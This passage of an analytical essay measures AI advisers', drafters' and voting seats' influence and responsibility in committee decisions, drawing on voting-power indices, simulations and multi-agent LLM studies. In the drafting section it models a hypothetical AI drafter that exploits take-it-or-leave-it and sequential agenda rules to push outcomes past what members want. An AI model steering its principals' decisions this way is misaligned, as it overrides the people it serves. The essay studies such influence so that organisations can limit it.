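| Chance of following the advice | AI's influence | Each person's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.296 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.688 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.944 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The adviser has more influence than any one voter once the voters each follow its advice about 31% of the time. Its influence also depends on whether they follow the advice on the same proposals. If all three follow it on the same random half of the proposals and ignore it on the rest, the adviser's influence is 1/2, compared with 11/16 when each follows it half the time independently of the others.

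The votes cast give more information. If the AI recommended a loan and the committee approved it 3–0, each yes voter was following the advice with probability 2/3. Opposite advice would have stopped the loan if at least two of them were followers, which has probability 20/27, or 0.74. After a 2–1 approval, one follower among the two yes voters is enough, which has probability 8/9. If the committee voted against the advice, reversing the advice would not have changed the outcome.

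### Effects that pass through a clinician

Some AI systems affect the outcome both directly and through other people. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates an AI and a clinician treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each of up to 20 rounds, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the patient receives it unless the clinician overrides the AI.

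When a simulated patient dies, the researchers can estimate the chance that a different recommendation would have saved the patient. A high chance does not mean that the treatment recommended instead was better, because the clinician might have rejected it and chosen something else that worked.

To isolate this route, the researchers first simulate the different recommendation and record how the clinician would act afterwards. They then rerun the case with the AI's actual recommendations but make the clinician act as recorded. Any change in the patient's chance of survival is the *clinician-specific effect* of the AI's recommendation.

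The clinician-specific effect was often large. At one fairly high level of trust in the AI, almost 40% of the recommendation changes that would have raised the chance of survival by at least 80 percentage points had a clinician-specific effect that alone exceeded 75 points. The effect fell to zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely and never intervened.

When the clinician trusts the AI completely, the AI has no influence through the clinician, because its treatment goes ahead by default and its whole effect counts as direct. If the clinician had to approve every treatment, the same trust would count as influence through the clinician. An organisation could therefore make its AI look more like an adviser by adding an approval step, even if nobody ever refused approval.

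*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an act into a part that runs through later decisions and a part that runs through the patient's condition. In one simulated case, the patient would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI in the tenth round. Of that effect, 45.6% came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition.

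Dividing the first part between the AI and the clinician is harder, because their separate effects do not add up to their joint effect. In the simulations, the discrepancy was as high as 95%. The researchers therefore use the Shapley value, the source of the Shapley–Shubik index. If *E* is the effect that passes through a given set of agents, the clinician's share is

½ *E*(clinician) + ½ [*E*(clinician and AI) − *E*(AI)]

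This is the average of what the clinician adds when counted first and when counted second. In the same case, 26.5% of the total effect ran through the AI's later recommendations. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen those recommendations should bear only the remaining 73.5% of the blame.

The same approach explains A's power of 0.9 in the committee of three. Suppose A's vote stays the same, but B responds as if A had switched. B's chance of voting yes changes by 0.8, and B's vote is critical half the time, so 0.4 of A's power comes from its influence on B. The other 0.5 comes from A's own vote. An adviser without a vote has no direct effect. In the earlier example, the adviser's power is 11/16, and a third of it comes from its influence on each of the three people.

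These calculations require a model of how everyone would have responded in situations that never arose. Even with a simulator, the researchers needed an extra assumption about how chance enters each decision. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

### How language models influence one another

Influence among language models is easier to measure, because researchers can rerun a discussion with one message removed. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) put 2,400 questions to groups of three AI agents, all copies of the same small model from the Qwen, Llama or Gemma family. Each agent answered alone, then read the others' answers and reasoning and could revise its own over three rounds. In a control condition, agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' responses.

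For cases in which an agent changed its answer, the researchers also made it answer immediately, before it had written any new reasoning. With Qwen, this immediate answer matched the agent's eventual one 65.4% of the time when the agent had read the others' messages, against 22.3% when it had only reflected. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. An agent's written reasons may therefore often justify a choice it had already made on reading the messages, which makes a transcript poor evidence of what persuaded the agent.

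The researchers showed agents only the answers or only the reasoning from the others' messages, and found that reasoning accounted for 69% of the influence with Qwen and 60% with Gemma. Telling an agent that a message came from someone with a good track record influenced it more than saying it came from a professor.

Discussion made the agents agree far more than it made them accurate. Compared with a vote before the discussion, the majority's accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points at most. Unanimous wrong answers became 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control condition. Batra and colleagues also calculated how many independent voters three agents were worth:

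*n*<sub>eff</sub> = 3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' being right. On questions that had initially divided them, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after 12 rounds of discussion, against 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection alone. Such a committee would have three votes and little more than one opinion.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers an explanation for the small gain in accuracy. In its model, an agent treats each answer it reads as further evidence for that answer, so right and wrong answers gain support in proportion to the support they already have. A single discussion can raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but on average that belief does not change. In tests on seven benchmarks, a simple vote among five Qwen agents averaged 76.9% accuracy, while the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. The model ignores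 the content of arguments, so it probably does not describe discussions in which one agent can prove that it is right.

The order of messages can matter as much as their content. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that agents placed later in a discussion had more influence, whether they were right or wrong. In one experiment, 40 agents had the correct answer, and adding 20 agents with a wrong answer after them was enough to produce a 50% change in the result.

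The researchers also tested nine models with the correct agents placed last. On logic problems, this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 41.2% to 64.0%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 87.2% to 90.4%. Going last was an advantage here, whereas the first voter has the most power in Bovens and Beisbart's example. Their voters can influence only those who vote after them, while these agents all read one another's answers before revising. Neither study of influence tested the most capable models, but an organisation could check whether order affects its own system by shuffling the agents.

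### How far people follow AI advice

People's responses to AI advice vary greatly with the task. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports an experiment in which people solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles incorrectly. People who consulted it followed its advice more than 90% of the time when it was right and about 80% when it was wrong.

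The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence if the wrong advice matched the tempting answer, because some people would have given that answer anyway. Likewise, in the committee example, a person who agrees with the AI's advice 80% of the time follows it only 60% of the time and agrees by chance the other 20%.

Advice had no such effect in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT, with another person or with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much they decided to give. People may defer to an AI about the answer to a puzzle but not about how generous to be. Committee decisions usually involve both facts and values, so neither result applies directly to them.

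There is less evidence about groups. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people reflect on their views before a group discusses a policy. Opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points with the AI tool, 0.76 with a static version and 0.79 with neither, and the differences were not statistically significant. The tool was meant to prompt reflection, so these results are weak evidence about an AI that recommends how to vote.

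Organisations may also use several AI advisers at once. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had people make 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AIs, and defined reliance on a divided panel as following its majority. Such a panel is itself a small committee. If a person always follows the majority of three independent advisers, each adviser's recommendation is critical half the time. If all three run the same model and always agree, no single recommendation is critical, even though the model's output determines every decision.

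### Persuasion by good reasons

Suppose an AI tells a committee that a borrower has defaulted on two earlier loans, and three members who had meant to approve a new loan vote against it. The AI influenced the decision through their votes, even if it was the facts that changed their minds.

The AI still made a difference, since the committee would have approved the loan if nobody had mentioned the defaults. But the objection shows that the AI's measured influence depends on which part of its advice the analyst changes. If the AI had reported the defaults and recommended approval anyway, the three people would probably still have refused the loan. If so, its information had a large influence and its recommendation had almost none. If they would instead have followed the AI's recommendation whether it was to approve or refuse, they were deferring to the AI, and its reasons did not matter.

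Even when advice includes reasons, it may persuade because of something else, such as who it seems to come from. When Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's message as the reader's own earlier response, the reader gave the same text much more weight. People might also accept a weak argument because it comes from a system they trust.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) tests whether language models change people's minds in an acceptable way. It randomly assigned people to discuss policy proposals with a model, and compared the changes in their views with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which people had studied and discussed the same proposals together. A close match would be reassuring about a model's influence on the whole group, but could not show that any particular person changed their mind for a good reason.

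Voters who are persuaded by good reasons also remain responsible for their votes. Shares of influence need not add up to one, so we can attribute more of a decision to the adviser without attributing less to the people who took its advice.

### What data would reveal an adviser's influence

Voting records cannot show whether members follow an AI or just think like it. Bovens and Beisbart suggest looking at who votes first, or switching one person's vote in an experiment to see whether another person's vote changes too.

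The simplest way to measure the influence of advice is to record people's choices before and after they see it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes the cases in which a person's first choice differed from the AI's recommendation and counts how often the person switched. This can overstate the AI's influence, because some people would have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

When the same researchers didn't have people's first choices, they compared people who received advice with a control group who did not. Suppose an AI recommends a loan that 40% of the control group and 70% of the advised group would approve. The advice won over 30% of people out of a possible 60%, so the acceptance rate is one half. The researchers set the rate to zero when people moved away from the advice. That suits a study of reliance, but it would hide any opposition an AI provoked.

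In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made a choice, then saw either a recommendation or the message "No advice available", and could change their answer. If an organisation withheld advice at random, it could use the cases without advice to estimate how often people change their answers on second thoughts alone.

The organisation should withhold advice from the whole committee, because members who saw it could pass it on to the rest. It could also vary when the advice arrives, as Natali et al. (2026) do when they compare groups that deliberate before seeing an AI's answer with groups that see it first.

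The AI would still write a recommendation on every proposal, so the organisation could compare hidden advice with the committee's decisions. The hypothetical committee of three would side with the advice 27/32 of the time when it saw it and half the time when it did not. The difference of 11/32 is half the AI's influence of 11/16, because withholding advice is a smaller change than reversing it.

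A real board might not make enough decisions for a precise estimate. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 issues in 2025. If SKAI had written a recommendation on each and the fund had hidden a random half of them, the fund could have estimated a gap of this size only to within about 20 percentage points. Hiding useful advice could also lead to worse decisions. An easier first step would be to record the directors' provisional votes before showing them SKAI's analysis, and their final votes afterward.

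## Drafting: power over what is put to the vote

Advice affects a vote by changing how members want to vote, but an AI that drafts a committee's proposals can affect the result even if nobody changes their mind, because members can choose only among the options in front of them. The ability to decide which proposal goes to the vote is called *agenda power*. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of a real committee decision, concludes that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control what a group decides.

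### Take it or leave it

The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). In it, an official such as a school superintendent puts a budget to local voters, who can approve or reject it but cannot propose another. If they reject it, spending goes to a level fixed by law, called the *status quo*, which may be zero. An official who wants to spend as much as possible will therefore propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to the status quo.

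Suppose a committee of three, A, B and C, is deciding what share of a reserve fund, from 0 to 1, to spend on a project, and an AI drafts the proposal. A would like to spend 0.1, B 0.3 and C 0.5. These are their *ideal points*, and each member prefers whichever option is closer to their own. A proposal needs two votes to pass, and if nothing passes, the committee spends 0.

If members can amend the draft freely, they will end up at 0.3. A and B would vote to lower any higher figure to 0.3, and B and C would vote to raise any lower one to 0.3.

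Now suppose that the AI favours spending 0.8 and the members can only accept or reject its draft. B wants to spend 0.3 and would be 0.3 short of that if the committee spent nothing, so B will accept any draft below 0.6. By the same reasoning, A's limit is 0.2 and C's is 1. The AI can therefore get B's and C's votes for a draft of 0.59, almost twice what B wants. All three members would prefer 0.5 to 0.59, but none of them can propose it.

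The AI gets so much because spending nothing is a bad result for B. If rejecting the draft meant spending 0.2, B would accept no more than 0.4. If it meant spending 0.3, the AI could not raise spending at all. Romer and Rosenthal used this logic to criticise a plan to make US government programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. The plan was supposed to cut spending, but it could have strengthened the agencies, because Congress would have had to choose between an agency's proposal and nothing. An organisation with an AI drafter could limit the AI's power by ensuring that rejecting a draft leaves the committee with a tolerable result, such as last year's budget.

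### Power as sensitivity

The voting-power indices miss all of this, because they give a drafter without a vote, like an adviser without one, a power of 0. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis complained that such indices ignore proposals and strategy, and called for a moratorium on studies that use them. Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, try to repair the approach instead. They measure a player's power by how sensitive the outcome is to that player's preferences:

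*D<sub>i</sub>* = ∂*x*\* / ∂*λ<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x*\* is the outcome and *λ<sub>i</sub>* is player *i*'s ideal point. A value of 1 means that if the player's ideal point moves slightly, the outcome moves by the same amount.

If the AI favours 0.5, it drafts 0.5 and the proposal passes. Its power is 1 and each member's is 0, because a small change in what the AI favours would change the result by the same amount, while a small change in what any member wants would not change it at all. If the AI favours 0.8, it can get only 0.6 (assuming that B votes yes when indifferent). Its power is now 0, because it would still get 0.6 if it favoured 0.81. B's power is 2, because B's limit rises twice as fast as B's ideal point.

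It seems wrong to say that an AI has no power when it has just doubled the committee's spending. Napel and Widgrén also suggest looking at the largest change a player could have caused by wanting something quite different. Counting changes in either direction, the two versions give:

| Player | Ideal point | Effect of a small change | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafter | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
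| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The second version fits the case better. If the AI had favoured spending nothing, the committee would have spent nothing. If B or C had wanted to spend nothing, the AI would have had to win A's vote with a draft of 0.2.

B's and C's votes are both critical when the draft passes 2–1, but only B's preferences limit the AI's draft. C would accept anything up to 1, so C could not credibly threaten to reject 0.6. Widgrén and Napel (2002), in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, therefore count a critical vote as powerful only if it belongs to the critical voter who least wants change.

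To measure power before anyone's preferences are known, Napel and Widgrén average the sensitivity over all the ideal points that the players might have. In their example, five voters consider a take-it-or-leave-it proposal that needs four votes, and every ideal point between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The drafter's power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. The same calculation for a committee of three gives:

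| Rule | Drafter | Each member |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three must approve, no amendments | 0.813 | 0.125 |
| All three must approve, no amendments | 0.469 | 0.354 |
| Majority rule with free amendment | 0 | 0.333 |

The measure also separates power from luck. Napel and Widgrén imagine four boys deciding how to spend an afternoon. The eldest makes a proposal and the other three vote on it. The eldest's little brother has no say but shares many of his tastes, so he gets what he wants more often than the boys who vote.

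### Whether power depends on preferences

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject measures of this kind. They regard power as a general ability that should not depend on what a player wants, just as salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. The objection also matters in practice, because the drafter's 0.813 depends on the assumption that all ideal points are equally likely. If every member always wanted to spend at least 0.5, the drafter would always get its way and its power would be 1.

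In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), Napel and Widgrén reply that what a player can achieve depends on how others will respond, and therefore on what others want. They add that showing an ability exists is not enough to measure it, because abilities vary in degree, as the solubility of salts does. They also doubt that there is a clear line between being unable and being unwilling. Braham and Holler would say that a phobia of lifts limits what somebody can do, but that a strong preference for the stairs does not.

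The reply is convincing about other people's preferences, because the limit of 0.6 comes from B and a description of the AI's abilities would be incomplete without it. The reply is less convincing about the drafter's own preferences, which mostly determine where the result falls between 0 and 0.6. An organisation can report that range without deciding what its AI wants, or whether it wants anything.

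Another option is to vary the AI's assumptions instead of its wishes. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model AI agents that each represent a person. An agent's expected position is a weighted average of what that person wants and the AI's *prior*, its starting assumption about what people generally want. The prior gets less weight as the person reveals more.

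The same idea could apply to drafting. Suppose the committee's chair asks for a draft that spends 0.3, the model's prior is 0.5, and the chair's instructions get three-quarters of the weight. The draft will spend 0.35, which B and C will pass. The outcome has a sensitivity of 0.75 to the chair's wishes and 0.25 to the model's prior, so most of the drafter's power belongs to the chair.

### Several drafts and the right to amend

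An AI can write 30 drafts almost as easily as one. If the hypothetical committee chooses among them by majority vote, the draft closest to 0.3 will win, because B and at least one other member will prefer it to any other draft. For example, the committee would choose a draft of 0.35 over one of 0.59.

The spread of the drafts matters more than their number. With thirty drafts between 0.5 and 0.6, the committee would still spend at least 0.5. If the drafts were instead scattered at random between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one fell within 0.05 of B's ideal would be 10% with one draft, 65% with ten and 97% with 32.

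A drafter may have its own reasons to offer a choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who needs one person's approval but is unsure exactly what that person wants. A single ambitious proposal risks a veto. Under reasonable conditions, the proposer does best to offer every option between the status quo and its own ideal, although this "largely nullifies" its bargaining power. An AI that could forecast the members' votes accurately would have less reason to offer so many options.

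The right to amend works only if members use it. Suppose they are busy and leave any draft alone if it is within 0.1 of B's ideal. The AI can then get up to 0.4 by asking for slightly more than B wants. Assuming that the AI has to submit a draft, these are the results it could obtain under different procedures:

| Procedure | Results the drafter can obtain |
|---|---|
| One draft, no amendments | 0 to 0.6 |
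| One draft, no amendments, all three must approve | 0 to 0.2 |
| One draft, no amendments, rejection means spending 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| One draft, members amend it only if it is more than 0.1 from B's ideal | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Drafts at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, members choose | 0.3 |
| Free amendment | 0.3 |

### Redrafting after each vote

Many drafts can also increase a drafter's power if the members see them one at a time. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, consider a drafter who can make a new proposal after each vote, with whatever passed last as the new status quo. In their example, there are four options and *z* is the status quo:

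| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The drafter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*. A majority prefers each proposal to the one before, so short-sighted voters will pass all three and end up with *w*, although they all prefer *z* to *w*.

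The voters cannot avoid *w* by looking ahead. If they reject *y* in the first round, the drafter still has two rounds left, enough to get from *z* to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote for *y*, knowing it will lead to *w*.

Ali and colleagues prove that a drafter with enough rounds gets its favourite outcome if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both the drafter and a majority prefer. In their standard model, this condition almost always holds when a decision has at least three dimensions, such as separate budgets for three projects, but usually fails with one or two. In the hypothetical committee, which is choosing a single number, the AI could not get past 0.6 by redrafting. The result also requires a deadline and a single drafter who makes all the proposals. An organisation could therefore reduce an AI drafter's power by letting members make proposals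 too, or by holding a separate vote on each issue.

### AI drafts for groups in practice

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, presented in 2024, drafts statements that people who disagree might all accept. The study of the system involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each member of a group of up to five writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts group statements, for example 32 of them, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winner or a few leading statements. Members rank the statements they see and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write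 new drafts.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Members could choose among drafts and ask for changes, but only after the system had discarded most of the drafts through a simulated election. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that this election was the main reason groups endorsed the statements so highly.

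Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that members might not feel well represented by the drafts, even if the system counts the votes fairly. The original version ruled out exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts varied. The researchers suggest letting members see and correct the system's predictions, which would give them some control over the shortlist. After the round of criticism, the system also tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight, an effect that may be welcome but that counting the members' votes would not reveal.

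*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name that spreads the drafting more widely. Each user has an AI agent that learns the user's views through an interview and can then take part in deliberations while the user is away. Any agent can add a statement if it thinks an important position is missing, and all the agents rank all the statements. Users can edit their agent's opinions, rankings and statements at any time. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

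With so many possible authors, no single agent should have much agenda power. But the agents' opinions were rather alike. The average similarity between opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745 for those that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the underlying model's prior may be replacing what the agents know about their users. They measured only opinions, but the same agents also write the draft statements. If the drafts are equally alike, users may have little more choice than a committee choosing among 30 drafts between 0.5 and 0.6.

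Users also have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Each week, the platform emails each user about the recent action by their agent that another AI judged most likely to misrepresent them. That AI therefore has some influence over which drafts people check.

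## When power before the vote and responsibility after it disagree

In the hypothetical committee of four people and an AI, where three votes pass a proposal, the AI has a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 0.375. Its degree of responsibility for a particular approval can be 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. Both measures fit into one formula, which helps to explain why they differ.

### Power as average responsibility

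Abizadeh and Vetta write a whole family of power measures as

*Ψ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *α<sub>i</sub>*(*S*) P(*S*)

where *S* runs over all the ways the members could vote, *α<sub>i</sub>*(*S*) is the score that member *i* gets in each case, and P(*S*) is the probability of that case. If a critical vote scores 1, any other vote scores 0 and all cases are equally likely, the result is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

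Using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility as the score gives a different average. Suppose the AI votes yes and each of the four people flips a coin:

| People voting yes | Probability | Result | AI's vote critical | AI's degree of responsibility for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5/16 | fails | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6/16 | passes 3–2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/16 | passes 4–1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | passes 5–0 | 0 | 1/3 |

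The fourth column averages 6/16, or 0.375. The last column averages

6/16 × 1 + 4/16 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 1/3 = 25/48

which is about 0.52. This is the AI's degree of blame for passing the proposal, as Chockler and Halpern define it, if the AI considered all 16 combinations of the people's votes equally likely before it voted. The extra 7/48 comes entirely from lopsided votes, with 6/48 from the 4–1 results and 1/48 from the 5–0 result. Scores that give more credit for lopsided votes produce higher averages, such as 0.55 for Felsenthal and Machover's measure of responsibility and 0.6 for the recursive measure.

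Partial credit also separates the power to pass a proposal from the power to reject one. Abizadeh and Vetta point out that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure cannot do this, because every case in which a member's yes vote is critical has a matching case in which the same member's no vote is critical. Partial credit has no such symmetry. If the AI switched from yes to no in a 4–1 vote, the proposal would still pass and the AI's score would fall from 1/2 to 0. The quota therefore affects the two kinds of blame differently:

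| Votes needed | Penrose–Banzhaf | Blame for passing, if the AI votes yes | Blame for rejection, if the AI votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.375 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.536 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.388 |

Under unanimity, an AI that votes no always helps cause a rejection, but it usually shares the responsibility with people who also voted no. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure counts only the one case in 16 where the AI is the sole opponent.

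### Committees that mostly agree

The gap between the two approaches grows when members tend to agree. When each person independently approves 90% of proposals, an AI that votes yes has a critical vote only about 5% of the time, but its degree of blame for passing a proposal is still 0.41, because most proposals pass 5–0 or 4–1.

The US Supreme Court shows how far a real committee can be from the coin-flip model. *A Behavioural Power Index* (Kaniovski and Leech, 2007) studied three groups of nine justices that decided 2,209 cases in total. If the justices had voted by coin flip, each one's vote would have been critical 27.3% of the time. Based on the actual votes, the figure ranged from 0.9% for Hugo Black to 14.2% for David Souter. In two of the three groups, the most common result was a unanimous vote for the party bringing the case, and the second most common was a unanimous vote against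 it.

Black's vote was almost never critical, but his degree of responsibility for each unanimous decision was 1/5. These findings are compatible because the Court would have reached nearly all the same results if Black alone had switched sides, but his vote still helped produce them.

Halpern considers a version of the degree of responsibility that would remove this credit. It lets an analyst imagine only circumstances at least as normal as what actually happened. In a committee that nearly always agrees, imagining that two members dissented could break this rule. No vote in a 5–0 decision would then count as a cause, and every member's degree would be 0, which is the problem the degree was meant to solve. Halpern acknowledges the worry that judging what is normal gives the analyst too much freedom.

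### Committees close to the threshold

If the four people always split 2–2, the AI's vote is critical every time and its degree of responsibility is always 1. Its Penrose–Banzhaf measure is still 0.375, so this time the index understates the AI's importance.

Members of the German Pirate Party voted on proposals online and could delegate their votes to one another. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed almost 500,000 of these votes on 6,517 proposals. Both the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices underestimated how often members with many delegated votes could have decided the result. Members approved 71% of proposals on average, and a proposal typically needed two-thirds of the votes, so results were often near the threshold.

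Kling and colleagues made better predictions by assuming that all voters had the same chance of approving a given proposal, as in Straffin's model, but that this chance was usually high. They used a beta distribution with parameters 3.00 and 1.17, which has an average of about 0.72. Applying the same distribution to the four people on the hypothetical committee gives these probabilities that the AI's vote is critical:

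| Votes needed | People flip coins | People approve as often as the Pirate Party's users |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.375 | 0.19 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.063 | 0.38 |

When members tend to approve proposals, the AI's chance of being critical therefore halves under majority rule but rises sixfold under unanimity. To tell whether the index is too high or too low for its committee, an organisation would need to know how the usual level of support compares with the quota, as well as whether the members tend to agree.

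Kling and colleagues also distinguish *potential power*, the ability to decide a vote, from *exercised power*, which requires that the result would have been different without the member's vote. An AI that breaks a 2–2 tie by voting no has not exercised its power, because the proposal would have failed without its vote. Its vote was still critical, since a yes would have passed the proposal. They found that the most powerful users reversed the result in only about one in three of the votes they could have decided.

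### A record of 100 decisions

Suppose the hypothetical committee has made 100 decisions, and the four people split 4–0 in 50 of them, 3–1 in 30 and 2–2 in 20. Three votes are enough either to pass or to block a proposal, so it does not matter which way the majority voted. The AI's results depend on whether it always joined the majority of the people or always opposed it:

| How the people split | Decisions | AI's vote critical | AI's degree if it joins the majority | AI's degree if it opposes the majority |
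|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 50 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3–1 | 30 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2–2 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

The AI's vote was critical in 20% of decisions, compared with the 37.5% the index predicts. If the people had voted by flipping coins, the probability of so few ties would have been less than one in a thousand.

The average degree of 0.52 for an AI that joins the majority is close to 25/48 only by coincidence. If the people flipped coins, an AI that always joined the majority would average a degree of 0.67, and one that always opposed it would average 0.375. The value 25/48 is exactly halfway between these because an AI that votes without regard to the others is equally likely to join or oppose any majority.

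The AI's own behaviour changes its degree of responsibility but not how often its vote is critical. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) explains criticality in terms of a menu, the set of outcomes still available to a member once the others have voted. It defines the Banzhaf index as the proportion of the others' possible votes that leave the member with a choice between two outcomes instead of only one. A 2–2 split among the others gives the AI a choice and a 3–1 split does not, whichever way the AI votes. The degree of responsibility also depends on which side the AI took, because only votes for an outcome can help to cause it.

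The AI's vote affects how often each person's vote is critical, because that depends on how the others vote, including the AI. When the AI opposes the majority, a 3–1 split among the people becomes a 3–2 result, and all three people on the winning side cast critical votes. On average, each person's vote is critical in 32.5% of decisions if the AI always opposes the majority and in 10% if it always joins the majority.

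This affects any measure that divides critical votes into shares. For the US Supreme Court, Edelman and Chen counted how often each justice was in a five-justice majority and rescaled the totals to add up to 100%. The same method gives the AI a third of the committee's critical votes if it joins the majority, but 13% if it opposes the majority. The AI's vote was critical 20 times in both cases, but the people cast 90 more critical votes when the AI opposes the majority.

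Chockler and Halpern's degree is better suited than a share to averaging over many decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the degree was designed to be comparable between situations, whereas a share compares members only within one situation. But the degree can miss differences between members. In the paper's example, players 1 and 3 could together have prevented an outcome, and so could players 2 and 3. All three have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value gives player 3 two-thirds of the total and each of the others one-sixth.

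There is also more than one way to calculate how often a vote was critical. Kaniovski and Leech calculate separate rates for a member's yes votes and no votes, then average them, because they regard power as an ability, which should not depend on how often a member votes yes. Suppose the AI voted yes 90 times, with 12 critical votes, and no ten times, with eight critical votes. The simple rate is still 20%, but their index is 47%. The higher figure depends heavily on ten no votes, so an organisation that reports it should also report the simple rate.

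### Seats that run the same model

Suppose that two of the five seats run the same model and always vote alike. The committee approves a ruinous loan by four votes to one, with both AI seats and two people in favour. Neither AI vote was critical, because the loan would still have passed 3–2 if only one of the AI seats had voted no, but it would have failed if both had.

An investigator who looks at one seat at a time would find that each AI seat made no difference by itself and give it a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the investigator treats the model's answer as a single act, that act was critical and has a degree of 1. The degrees for the three ways in which such a committee can approve a proposal with the model's support are:

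| People voting yes | Result | Each AI seat | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4–1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5–0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If the three people flip coins and the model votes yes, the model's average degree of responsibility is 0.81, compared with 0.60 for each of its two seats. The model's degree is not the sum of its seats' degrees, which would be 2 after a 3–2 vote and 2/3 after a 5–0 vote.

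With three AI seats, the model could have stopped anything it approved, so its degree of responsibility is 1 even after a 5–0 vote, although each seat's is 1/3. The two people's votes could have mattered only if the AI seats could have split, as in Halpern's example of a voter with 1,000 votes. Each person's degree is 1/3 if the seats could have split and 0 otherwise.

The choice between the model's degree of responsibility and a single seat's should depend on what could have gone differently. If a fault in the model led both seats to approve the loan, correcting it would have changed both votes, so the model's degree is the relevant one for its developer. If only one seat had received faulty instructions, correcting them would have changed only that seat's vote, so that seat's degree would be relevant. Removing one seat and keeping the other would be a poor response to a fault in the model,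 even though each seat seems to bear little responsibility when assessed separately.

Using models from different developers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models share a developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent voters.

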